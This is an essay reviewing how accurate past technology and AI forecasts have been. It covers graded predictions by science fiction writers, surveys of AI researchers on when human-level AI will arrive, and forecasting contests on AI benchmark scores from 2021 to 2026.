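In 2022 Arb Research graded predictions by three science fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky had argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, and a common objection was that people are bad at predicting the distant future. In *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*, he says he commissioned the grading in response, and chose these writers because they had thought a lot about technology but were famous for their stories, not for being right.

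Arb ignored the authors' fiction, searched about a third of their non-fiction, and graded the predictions with help from contractors. The table below shows the results for predictions that looked at least thirty years ahead. Karnofsky's percentages leave out ambiguous cases and near misses, while the last column counts them as wrong.

| Author | Right | Wrong | Ambiguous or near miss | Hit rate without ambiguous cases | Hit rate if ambiguous cases are wrong |
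|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asimov | 23 | 29 | 14 | 44% | 35% |
| Clarke | 129 | 148 | 48 | 47% | 40% |
| Heinlein | 19 | 41 | 7 | 32% | 28% |

Karnofsky thinks Asimov's record is impressive because many of his predictions were detailed and far from obvious. In 1964 Asimov wrote that only unmanned ships would have landed on Mars by 2014. Clarke had a similar hit rate, but Karnofsky found his successes less striking. In 1949 Clarke expected robot explorers all over Mars by about 1983. Of Heinlein's 18 difficult predictions, one was right, 16 were wrong and one was ambiguous or a near miss. Some of Heinlein's correct predictions were easy, such as that there would be no time travel.

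Karnofsky judged the overall record "fine", though he admits that he had no benchmark and that others might disagree. He argues that even a 50 percent hit rate on hard questions would be enough reason to take forecasts about advanced AI seriously. That may be true, but the results don't help much in judging timing. Most of the predictions had no clear date, so Arb usually assigned them the average time span of the author's dated predictions, and an assigned date can't show whether the author expected something too early or too late.

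In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had a language model regrade Asimov's predictions from one newspaper article, using much the same scale as Arb. The model gave the same grade as Arb to seven of the ten predictions it could match with Arb's, and its grades were generally harsher. The sample is very small, but it suggests that another grader could have given Asimov a lower score.

Spicer also cites a 2022 analysis by the programmer Dan Luu, who reached a much harsher conclusion. Luu started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists to avoid picking people whose records he already knew. Of the futurists he could score, Patrick Dixon did best, with 10 percent of his predictions right. The physicist Michio Kaku got 3 percent. Luu gave Ray Kurzweil 7 percent on a list that an admirer had scored at 86 percent. A few others made predictions that were mostly too vague or too far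 ahead to score.

Luu thinks the futurists failed because they applied a few big ideas, such as exponential progress, to subjects they knew little about, and rarely studied their own mistakes. People who knew a field deeply did better. Steve Yegge, a software engineer who had worked at Amazon and Google, got about half of his predictions right. But Luu chose the more successful forecasters from memory, so his comparison can't show how well experts do in general.

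### One forecast, several verdicts

In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) looked for studies of how accurate forecasts of ten years or more tend to be, and concluded that it is hard to learn much from the studies he found. He also paid the team behind the Department of Defense project to do a new study of long-range forecasts, and had trouble learning from that too.

Vague wording makes some forecasts hard to grade. A forecast from 1964 said that "a central data storage facility with wide access" would be in use between 1971 and 1991. Muehlhauser asks whether wide access means thousands of people, millions or billions. If thousands are enough, the online databases of the 1970s made the forecast right. If it means millions, the internet reached that many around 1990, just in time. If it means billions, the forecast was too early, because the internet didn't have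 a billion users until about 2005. A strict grader could call it wrong on any of these readings, since the internet keeps its data on a huge number of separate machines and not in a central facility.

Whether this forecast counts as correct also depends on the scoring system. Arb could have classed it as ambiguous, in which case it would not affect the hit rate. Under Kott and Perconti's loosest measure it would pass easily, because information retrieval kept improving and people still do research on it.

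Judges applying the same rule can also disagree about the same forecast. Albright's eight panelists differed greatly in how many of the hundred innovations they thought had arrived. They agreed most about plainly worded forecasts, such as satellite broadcasts to homes, and least about ambiguous ones, such as new techniques for keeping fit.

Even an undisputed hit rate is hard to interpret if the forecasters gave no probabilities. Getting half of your forecasts right is poor if you were 90 percent sure of each, but about what you would expect if you were 50 percent sure. The difficulty of the forecasts also matters. Nobody asked a group of well-informed people in 1967 to assess Kahn and Wiener's hundred innovations, so we can't tell whether they did better than anyone else would have. Fye and colleagues compared their forecasts with random guesses, but Muehlhauser doesn't find that comparison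 convincing.

Published hit rates may be too high because they leave out forecasts that nobody checked. The Department of Defense analysts thought 2,092 of their forecasts were clear enough to assess but could check only about half. The unchecked half may include a larger share of failures than the checked half, because companies and newspapers report a technology's arrival, but often nobody records its failure to arrive.

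### Which way the counted record leans

Forecasts of technologies that have to move, heal or destroy things have tended to be too early. Kahn and Wiener's list is the best evidence. If they gave each of its hundred innovations more than an 83 percent chance and were right about the odds, they should have expected fewer than 17 forecasts to fail. About 55 did. A list of this type can only err by being too early, but that doesn't explain why more than three times as many forecasts failed as they should have expected.

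Forecasts about computing and communications, by contrast, show little sign of a tendency to predict arrival too early, since most came true by their deadlines. But the studies with the highest hit rates counted any technology that arrived before its deadline as a success, however long before, so they could easily have missed a tendency to predict arrival too late. Fye and colleagues counted both errors and found them balanced, but their result is for all technologies together.

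None of these studies counts the technologies that arrived without anyone on the list predicting them. Kott and Perconti consider this a more serious limitation than the difficulty of grading, and it hides only failures to expect something soon enough. *Futurism's Track Record* gives an informal impression of what a fuller count might show: educated opinion has almost always badly underestimated what technology would make possible, while futurists have been better at seeing what was possible but often expected it too soon. A study that grades only futurists' written predictions will therefore tend to find that they were too early, because people who never imagined a technology didn't predict a date for it.

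If Albright is right, computing forecasts did well because they followed trends that were already visible. Their good record may not extend to forecasts about AI, even though AI is a computing technology, because Simon and Minsky had no measured trend in machine intelligence to follow.

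## Do AI researchers date human-level AI better than outsiders?

The best-known study of this question found that AI experts and non-experts predict much the same dates, but its comparison relied on a misread spreadsheet column. Surveys have since collected predictions from thousands of AI researchers, but the answers depend heavily on who replies and how the question is phrased.

### A misread column

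Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We’re Predicting AI—or Failing To*, used a database that Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter compiled for the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Wang and Potter searched the literature back to 1950 and found 257 predictions about AI, of which 95 gave some idea of when human-level AI would arrive. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year. He took the midpoint of any range, and he used the dates given for partial or superintelligent AI without adjusting them.

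Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 of these predictions as expert and 33 as non-expert. Experts often disagreed with each other by fifty years or more. But both groups favoured a date for human-level AI 16 to 25 years away, given in 21 of the expert predictions (34 percent) and 13 of the non-expert ones (39 percent). The 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala saw no sign that expertise improved the predictions.

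One popular explanation for the habit of predicting human-level AI in about twenty years is that it suits a researcher's career. The date is close enough to make the work seem relevant, but too far away for anyone to prove the researcher wrong before retirement. Another theory, the Maes-Garreau law, is that people expect AI to arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from dying. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 fell within five years of the expected death. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later analysis of an edited version of the database, also counts against the law. If the law were true, younger people would predict longer waits, but the correlation between age and predicted wait was -0.017, almost zero.

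Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, pointed out that the published data had no column showing who was an expert. One column did show how each person had arrived at the prediction, with eight possible entries, including "causal model", "outside view" and "expert authority". The entry was "expert authority" for 62 predictions, the same number that Armstrong and Sotala had called expert. They agreed that they had made a mistake.

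"Expert authority" seems to have covered both experts who went by intuition without giving reasons and non-experts who relied on what experts thought. An AI researcher who argued from a model was therefore grouped with the non-experts. Marcus Hutter, who works on the theory of general AI, was among the non-experts, while Brad Darrach, the journalist behind the disputed Minsky quotation, was among the experts. Five people, including Ray Kurzweil and I. J. Good, were in both groups. With experts and non-experts mixed in this way, it isn't very surprising that the two groups looked alike.

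Armstrong then re-sorted the predictions by the forecasters' fields. In the table below, AGI researchers work specifically towards general AI, and the other AI researchers work on narrower problems.

| Group | Predicted AI in 10 to 25 years | Predicted AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Others | 13% | 50% |
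| Everyone | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look quite different, though they are tiny. AI Impacts counted only 13 AGI researchers in its version of the data, so 54 percent is probably seven people. Among predictions made since 2000, the median was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers. AI Impacts did not check whether the gap was partly because the AGI researchers made their predictions earlier.

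So the study gives no reason to believe that experts and non-experts predict the same dates. It didn't test whether experts are more accurate, because most of the dates were still in the future. The evidence against the Maes-Garreau law still holds, since it didn't depend on the faulty column. The preference for dates about twenty years away is weaker than first reported. Armstrong still saw it in every group except the "others", but nearly as many ordinary AI researchers put AI more than 75 years away as put it about twenty years away.

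The resemblance to failed predictions was never strong evidence, because the predictions that had failed were bound to give fairly short waits. One made in 1970, for example, could have failed by 2012 only if it put AI less than 42 years away. AI Impacts did find that predictions made before and after 2000 gave similar waits, except that the six made before 1980 all gave waits shorter than the overall median of 30 years.

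An article on the website BreezyScroll about a 2023 survey still repeats the original claim despite its correction, citing 2012 research as showing that AI experts' predictions were no more accurate than the public's.

### People who volunteer a date

Nearly all the predictions in the MIRI database are public statements, and people with something exciting to say are more likely to make one. AI Impacts compared the statements with seven surveys of roughly similar people. Three surveys gave dates in the same range as the statements, and the other four gave dates from two years earlier to 23 years later. AI Impacts estimates that surveys give dates about a decade later than public statements do. The real difference could be larger, because somebody who says publicly that AI will exist by 2060 may privately expect it much sooner, and the database would still record 2060.

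The same thing probably happened in the field's early decades. Many of the computer scientists whom the AI researcher Donald Michie surveyed in 1972 were far less optimistic than Simon and Minsky, but people remember the latter's forecasts.

News coverage in late 2026 could give a similarly skewed impression. In November, Mother Jones quoted Daniel Kokotajlo as expecting an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, "in 2027 after all". The magazine had deliberately chosen some of the most alarmed people in AI safety. It added that even in their small community, the consensus was that the extreme risks were more likely a few years away than a few months.

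Experts may also be self-selected. Someone who thinks general AI is close has more reason to work on it than someone who thinks it is a century off. The AGI researchers' early dates may therefore partly reflect what they believed before they entered the field, rather than what they learned there.

### The surveys

A survey can reach people who would never have volunteered a date. Müller and Bostrom (2025), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, report a survey of 170 people from four groups, conducted in 2012 and 2013. They asked when machines would be able to carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median answer for a 50 percent chance was 2040 among people who had attended AGI conferences and 2050 among the most-cited AI researchers. The gap is smaller than in the MIRI data but in the same direction.

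AI Impacts began a longer series of surveys in 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that the first survey invited 1,634 authors from two leading machine learning conferences, and 352 of them (21 percent) replied. They estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defined as the point when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. That is much harder than matching a typical person in most professions. A different team surveyed a similar population in 2019 for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), but asked about machines that could collectively do almost all economically relevant tasks.

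AI Impacts repeated its own question in 2022, 2023 and December 2024. It published the latest results in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The table shows the date by which each survey put the chance at 50 percent. Most of the dates for AI Impacts' surveys come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the latest survey. The last column covers a separate question about full automation, which AI Impacts asked some of its respondents.

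| Survey | Respondents | Machines can do | 50% chance by | All occupations automatable, 50% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 | Most professions | 2040–2050 | – |
| 2016 | 352 | Every task | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2019 | 296 | Almost all economically relevant tasks | 2060 | – |
| 2022 | 738 | Every task | 2059 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | Every task | 2047 | 2116 |
| 2024 | 1,580 | Every task | 2042 | 2098 |

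A single date makes researchers look more certain and more united than they are. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the combined forecast in the 2023 survey gave a 10 percent chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027, and a 50 percent chance by 2047. AI Impacts noted that individual researchers also disagreed a lot, so the combined forecast isn't what a typical respondent believes.

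Between 2016 and 2022, researchers' date for AI that can do every task moved only two years earlier. It then moved twelve years earlier in the fourteen months before the 2023 survey, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and another five years earlier by the end of 2024. If researchers had been making good use of what they knew, we would expect some revisions to go the other way, because anyone who can foresee moving their date earlier next year should move it now. If anything, each year that passes without human-level AI should push the date slightly later. Three revisions aren't many, and different people answered each time, but they suggest that researchers as a group were too slow to anticipate progress, though they can't show whether the latest date, 2042, is also too late.

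The surveys have their own selection problem, which may be getting worse. The response rate fell from 21 percent in 2016 to 15 percent in 2023 and 10 percent in 2024, when AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and got 2,052 replies. It then removed people it had invited by mistake, which left 1,580. A reader commenting on the risk estimates in Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) objected that researchers who aren't worried about AI may not have opened the survey. People who think human-level AI is very far off might also not reply.

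AI Impacts' *FAQ* argues that the survey's method is substantially stronger than is typical for surveys of AI researchers. The team also compared response rates across groups of researchers in 2023 and found that most were similar. This is somewhat reassuring, but nobody knows when the people who didn't reply expect AI to arrive.

A bias in the sample could also make the survey dates too late. AI Impacts found its respondents through published papers, and Portfolio reports that it probably reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the conferences and in the journal it used. Those researchers can see systems that nobody outside has used, but their jobs and often their shares depend on AI's success, so their dates wouldn't necessarily be better. The 2024 results were also more than eighteen months old when they came out.

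Some outsiders expect human-level AI sooner than researchers do, while others expect slower progress. Sarma and colleagues found in early 2026 that both prediction markets and models that extrapolate computing power had central estimates in the 2030s, while the latest large survey of researchers available to them gave 2047. The definitions differ, which may explain some of the gap. In a panel study that Portfolio cites, the public expected less progress than experts did on 71 percent of the forecasts. If human-level AI arrives in the early 2030s, the markets will have been more accurate than the researchers, who will probably have been more accurate than the public.

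### Every task or every job

The last column of the table shows that researchers' answers are inconsistent. AI Impacts defines full automation of labour as the point at which all occupations are fully automatable. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people should be able to do every occupation too. Researchers should therefore give the same date for occupations as for tasks, or an earlier one. But their date for occupations was 56 years later in the 2024 survey and 105 years later in 2022.

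AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) tells respondents to consider when full automation is feasible, not when people will adopt it. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation as requiring economic deployment as well as capability, which would explain a delay but doesn't match the survey's definition. In *AI Impacts Survey*, thezvi asks whether researchers really expect to have AI that does everything better than people, including AI research, and then leave it unused for generations.

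The survey team doesn't know why the gap is so large. Portfolio reports that they think differences in the definitions and in how the questions are worded may account for some of it. Perhaps the word "occupation" makes people think of particular jobs, such as surgeon or judge, and it is easy to find something in those jobs that seems beyond a machine, whereas "every task" is so abstract that few objections come to mind.

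Different researchers answered the two questions, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. But changing the question moved the date by 56 years, while eight years of progress in AI moved the date for every task by only 19 years. This suggests that many respondents had no settled view of when human-level AI would arrive and formed one when they read the question.

Dates for individual tasks cause a similar problem. Todd's figure of about 2054 for solving a maths problem on the level of the Millennium Prizes also comes from a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, apparently this one. That is twelve years after the date given for an even chance that machines could do everything, including maths.

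A comparison between years is more trustworthy than any single date because AI Impacts has kept its questions almost the same. Both of its dates moved much earlier between 2022 and 2024, so the shift doesn't depend on which one is used.

### Why expertise helps so little

Before looking at any predicted dates, Armstrong and Sotala had reasons to think experts would be bad at predicting when human-level AI will arrive. Psychologists who study expert judgment, including Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, have found that experts tend to do well when they face the same kind of problem repeatedly and soon find out whether they were right. It also helps if they can break the problem into parts and analyse them objectively. A weather forecaster who predicts rain for the next day soon sees whether it rained, and does this thousands of times.

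Turing, Simon, Minsky and Good all died before human-level AI arrived, so they couldn't learn from the size of their errors. Because it can arrive for the first time only once, a researcher today may have spent thirty years learning how to build AI systems and still have had no practice at predicting when it will arrive.

Armstrong and Sotala go further and argue that when many experts disagree, their opinions can't come from their expertise. That is probably too strong for this field. Two researchers might know a lot about different obstacles and use that knowledge to reach dates that are decades apart. But an outsider still has no good way to tell which of them to believe.

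How predictable progress is also depends on the type of work that remains. Armstrong and Sotala distinguish between "grind", which takes hard work and money, and insight, which takes a new idea. People are fairly good at predicting grind. Managers can often estimate how long a project will take, as long as they aren't doing the work themselves, and projected release dates for video games are usually too optimistic but not ridiculous. Moore's law may be the best example, since the efforts of many engineers averaged out to steady exponential growth.

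Insight is much harder to predict. Their example was the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859 and was still unproven when they wrote. Mathematicians rarely try to predict when somebody will solve such a problem, even though they know exactly what they are trying to prove. With human-level AI, nobody can list the missing ideas or be sure that any are missing.

Many of the predictions in the database assumed that AI would arrive once computers matched some property of the brain, such as its number of operations per second. These predictions treat human-level AI as grind, which is reasonable only if the forecaster can show that no new insight is needed, and most forecasters didn't try to show this. Armstrong and Sotala thought that one of the few convincing cases was for whole brain emulation, which means scanning a brain in detail and simulating it on a computer. Forecasts that extrapolate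 time horizons or computing power face the same objection. A possible reply is that a long trend already includes the insights people had along the way, but this works only if new insights keep coming at a similar rate.

AI researchers still disagree about whether AGI requires a fundamental breakthrough. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an online poll of 103 researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in October 2026. About 52 percent thought AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough, 19 percent thought current methods were enough, and 26 percent thought they might be. In the same poll, 22 percent said that AGI already existed. The poll is small and may not be representative, but many researchers disagree with forecasters who are sure that current methods need only more work.

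Armstrong and Sotala recommend that forecasters split the problem into parts and turn their reasoning into an explicit model, because in other fields even simple models often predict better than the experts who supplied their criteria. They also recommend interim predictions, such as forecasts of next year's AI systems. Within a year, the forecaster will know whether they expected too much or too little, although such a forecast can't show when human-level AI will arrive.

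## How have forecasts of AI progress since 2021 turned out?

Since 2021, several groups have asked people to forecast AI test scores and other measurable results a few months or years ahead, then graded the forecasts. Most of these forecasts have a clear target and a deadline, so they are much easier to grade than older ones. At first, people badly underestimated test scores. By 2025, one group of AI enthusiasts was close on average, while a broader panel of experts still gave forecasts that were too low. Some forecasts of AI's effects outside the tests were too high, and others were too low.

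### A maths score that jumped in a day

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned one of the first of these contests, which he later reviewed in *AI forecasting two years in*. The contest ran on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accurate predictions. They predicted the best score any AI system would have reached on each of four benchmarks (standard sets of test problems) by the end of each June from 2022 to 2025. MATH consists of problems from mathematics competitions, and MMLU consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to professional level. The other two tested video recognition and whether an image classifier could correctly label pictures altered to fool it.

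The best MATH score at the time was 6.9 percent. The forecasters predicted 12.7 percent by June 2022 and about 52 percent by June 2025, and Steinhardt found the second figure hard to believe. But on 30 June 2022 Google announced that its Minerva model had scored 50.3 percent. The best MMLU score was 67.5 percent, while the forecasters had predicted 57.1. Both results fell outside the forecasters' 90 percent confidence ranges. The video score was slightly higher than predicted, and the score on altered pictures was slightly lower.

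Minerva's result came out on the day of the deadline. Until then the MATH record was about 7 percent, so if the deadline had been one day earlier, the forecast for 2022 would have been too high. A one-day difference doesn't affect the assessment of the 2025 forecast, because AI came within two points of it three years early.

The prizes were small, about $20 per person for each question, and Hypermind's software limited how much uncertainty people could express. But Steinhardt also paid a respected forecasting group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 to predict the 2026 MATH score without that limit. Minerva's score in 2022 was already higher than Samotsvety's median forecast for 2026.

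In July 2022 Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the following June. The best MATH score in June 2023 was 69.6 percent, and he had given a 41 percent chance that it would be that low or lower. The MMLU result was at the 66th percentile of his forecast. The crowd on Metaculus, a website where anyone can submit forecasts, did about as well as he did. The Hypermind forecasters did worst, and the MMLU result was again far outside their range. Steinhardt had warned that their median of 72.5 percent looked too low, since combining two published methods should already have given 74.2 percent.

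Steinhardt had also listed possible sources of improvement. He expected only some of them to happen, but most did, and he forgot that developers would train larger models on more data. A paper published shortly after the deadline reported 84.3 percent on MATH for a version of GPT-4 that could run code. That result would not have counted even if it had come earlier, because the contest didn't allow calculators.

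AI researchers were also too cautious in AI Impacts' 2022 survey. Their median forecast for when AI would write simple Python programs was about 2027, but GPT-4 could write many such programs in 2023. Grey and Segerie write in *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) that AI capabilities often emerge faster than experts expect. These cases fit that pattern, but a July 2021 analysis of 64 Metaculus questions about AI, cited in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), found weak evidence that forecasters had expected faster progress than occurred.

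### Superforecasters and the Olympiad

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held a larger contest, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, between June and October 2022. Some of the 169 participants were experts on AI, climate change, nuclear war or pandemics. The others were superforecasters, generalists who had been unusually accurate in earlier tournaments. Participants made forecasts, tried to persuade one another, and could then change their answers.

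Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the 172 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The table shows the probabilities the two groups gave to the actual outcomes of four AI questions. QuALITY is a test of understanding long texts, and the International Mathematical Olympiad is a yearly contest for the best school students.

| What happened | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
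|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| AI's score on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| AI's score on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

These results are poor, but the four misses are related. Better language models raised all four scores, so anyone who underestimated language models would have missed on all of them. Some superforecasters also hadn't heard about Minerva, which reached 50 percent on MATH at around the time the first forecasts were due. In the first round, they gave only a 5 percent chance that the best MATH score in 2024 would be above 55 percent, which Steinhardt attributes to their not having predicted Minerva. They raised their forecasts in the later round.

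Even people who knew about Minerva could be too cautious. On Metaculus, the expected wait for an AI to win Olympiad gold fell from about ten years to about seven after the announcement. AI systems reached gold-medal level in three years, although the Metaculus question had stricter conditions.

The experts did better than the superforecasters on AI, but this may be because experts expect more progress in their own fields, rather than because they knew more. That tendency would make their forecasts worse where progress is slow, as in climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic and the experts more so. The experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024. The superforecasters' was 0.32 million, and the real figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate, and both did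 far better than a sample of the educated public.

Sarma and colleagues want to use results like these to decide whose long-range AI forecasts deserve more weight. That may work eventually, but Steinhardt's ranking is based on two benchmarks, and he had to estimate the tournament forecasters' accuracy because they had predicted scores for 2024, not 2023. FRI also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and how likely they thought various catastrophes were by 2100.

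### Continuing the line

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) compared the forecasters with two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Individual forecasters didn't beat either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's. There was weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it didn't beat trend extrapolation. FRI thinks the rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen or slow trends that continued.

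This explanation suggests that the result may not apply to AI benchmarks. The record score on MATH barely moved for almost a year and then rose sevenfold in a day, so anyone who had extrapolated the trend would also have missed the jump.

Extrapolation can also fail because the forecaster picks the wrong trend. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, built a well-known model that estimated when AI would have enough computing power to transform the economy. In a recent retrospective, quoted in a reader's comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading of *AI 2027*, the blogger Scott Alexander found that Cotra had been close on how much companies would spend and how fast computing would get cheaper. But she had assumed that better algorithms would make AI training about 30 percent more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200 percent. At that rate, efficiency doubles in under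 eight months, rather than the 2.6 years her assumption implied.

Cotra took her estimate of algorithmic progress mainly from one paper, which looked at an image-recognition task where researchers had already found the easy improvements. Algorithms were improving much faster on the harder tasks at the frontier. Cotra had said she was less certain of this estimate than of any other number in the model, but the error in it was enough to make her forecast date wrong.

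### A bullseye and some misses in 2025

Cotra did much better a few years later, when she came third out of 421 people in a survey about AI progress in 2025. The website AI Digest recruited the respondents mostly through X and its newsletter. Half of them expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, so the group was far more bullish than most researchers. Epoch AI, which tracks AI trends, analysed the results with the AI Digest and Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project.

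Respondents could add a range they were 80 percent sure would contain the answer. The last column shows the share of these ranges that did, ideally about 80 percent. A RE-Bench score of 1 equals human expert performance on a set of machine learning problems. SWE-bench Verified measures how well AI fixes real software bugs, Cybench how well it hacks, and OSWorld how well it does simple office work on a computer.

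| Question | When the survey opened | Median forecast | Result | Ranges that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |
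| Americans who call computers or advancing technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% | 73% |

On the five benchmarks, an average of 81 percent of the ranges contained the actual outcome, which is almost perfect calibration. The respondents who volunteered a range may have been more careful than the rest, but this is still very different from the result of Steinhardt's first contest.

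The FrontierMath forecast was less impressive than it looks. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced its o3 model and said it had scored about 25 percent, when the previous best was 2 percent. The median forecast was about 30 percent below the eventual result before the announcement and about 10 percent above it afterwards, so the two errors nearly cancelled out. Epoch's writer made a bigger mistake by predicting in May that the score would clearly pass 50 percent by the end of the year.

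Among the benchmarks, forecasts were furthest off on Cybench, a test of hacking. Some respondents said the test was hard without looking at how quickly scores were rising. Others thought AI companies wouldn't want to publish high scores because these might bring more scrutiny. Respondents made a similar mistake about biological and chemical weapons. The median respondent gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating in this area from medium to high in 2025, and it did. Many had argued that a model couldn't invent a new threat, but OpenAI's definition also covered giving beginners meaningful help with a known one.

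SWE-bench Verified was the only benchmark on which the median forecast was too high. Epoch AI was puzzled and doubted that faulty problems were to blame. OpenAI later audited 138 of the 500 problems, chosen because models often failed them, and reported that at least 59 percent of these had tests that rejected correct solutions. Those roughly 82 problems make up 16 percent of the benchmark, so a model that solved all the others would score about 84 percent. The forecast of 88 percent may therefore have been too high because of faulty tests rather than because AI was worse than people expected.

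Other scores are also hard to compare over time. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, halfway through the forecast period. The starting score for FrontierMath after o3 came from OpenAI, but the final score came from Epoch, whose tests of o3 had given at most about 19 percent. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) began as an attempt to forecast AI milestones but became an audit of the evidence. It found that new versions of a benchmark didn't always keep the same scale, that testers changed their methods, and that many results came from a few sources. An error of a few points in either direction therefore means little, but these problems couldn't explain the gap between a forecast of 12.7 percent and a result of 50.3 percent.

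### A panel of experts

The AI Digest's respondents were mostly young, interested in AI and worried about it. Since mid-2025, FRI has surveyed a broader panel that includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people from industry, superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025) reports that nearly all the forecasts in the first three rounds were far more conservative than the claims by heads of AI companies that superintelligence was imminent.

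Most of the panel's forecasts are for 2030 or 2040, but some early results suggest that its members are too cautious. In late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best score on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, would be 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed, according to Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

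A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems. Each of the four best earlier models had solved one, and between them they had solved three. GPT-5.2 solved five. That is a real improvement, but each problem is worth almost seven percentage points, so a small gain in ability can look like years of predicted progress in a few weeks.

In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts, superforecasters and the public to forecast METR's time horizons for AI systems. The best system at the time could complete tasks of an hour and a half with 80 percent success. The median expert expected this to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the superforecasters and the public gave similar figures. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. According to the institute's *Experts and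 Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), most of the growth that the experts expected over eight months had happened within three weeks of the start of the survey.

The same experts put even odds on AI reaching eight hours by 2030. Getting there from an hour and a half would take about 2.4 doublings, or less than a year at the four-month doubling time that Kokotajlo's group was using. Superforecasters said 2028, and the public said 2037. If the recent trend continues, the superforecasters will be less wrong than the experts, the reverse of what happened in the 2022 tournament.

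The panel's forecast about the Millennium Prize Problems may also have been too cautious. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of them by 2040. If either the proof of the Riemann hypothesis or OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result holds up, this happened little more than a year after the forecast. Few experts who gave 60 percent for 2040 can have thought it likely by 2026.

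FRI's panelists now expect AI to be slightly more important by 2040 than they did in mid-2025. FRI asked them to rate its importance on a ten-point scale, where 7 is a technology of the decade, like credit cards, and 8 is a technology of the century, like electricity. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89.

### Forecasts that ran ahead of events

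*AI 2027* made dozens of checkable claims about the months after it came out in April 2025, and most of the measurable ones were too early. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who helped write it, estimated how quickly each measure had moved compared with the scenario and put progress at 65 percent of the predicted pace. They had expected the best SWE-bench Verified score to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5. They had also expected OpenAI to be worth $500 billion in June, but it reached that valuation in October.

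Their biggest error about AI's usefulness was overestimating how much it speeds up AI research. Their figure was too high even for early 2025, before the scenario began, so at the end of the year they estimated that the speedup had only reached about the level where the scenario started. In a METR experiment using AI tools from early 2025, experienced programmers took longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI than when they weren't.

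But the scenario did well on some forecasts of AI use. It correctly predicted that AI agents able to order a meal or fill in a spreadsheet would struggle to attract many users in 2025. It also predicted that coding agents would begin to change programmers' work, and by September the annualised revenue of Anthropic's Claude Code was over $500 million. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion in the scenario.

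In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues graded the scenario again and put progress at 70 to 90 percent of the predicted pace, with a central estimate of 75 percent. The rise from 65 percent in the first grading is only weak evidence that progress was catching up with the scenario. They had dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores that had been so far off, and the result depends on how the predictions are averaged. Counting every prediction equally would have given 75 percent in the first grading too. Independent grading would also be more reliable, though Lifland and colleagues have been quite open about what their scenario got wrong.

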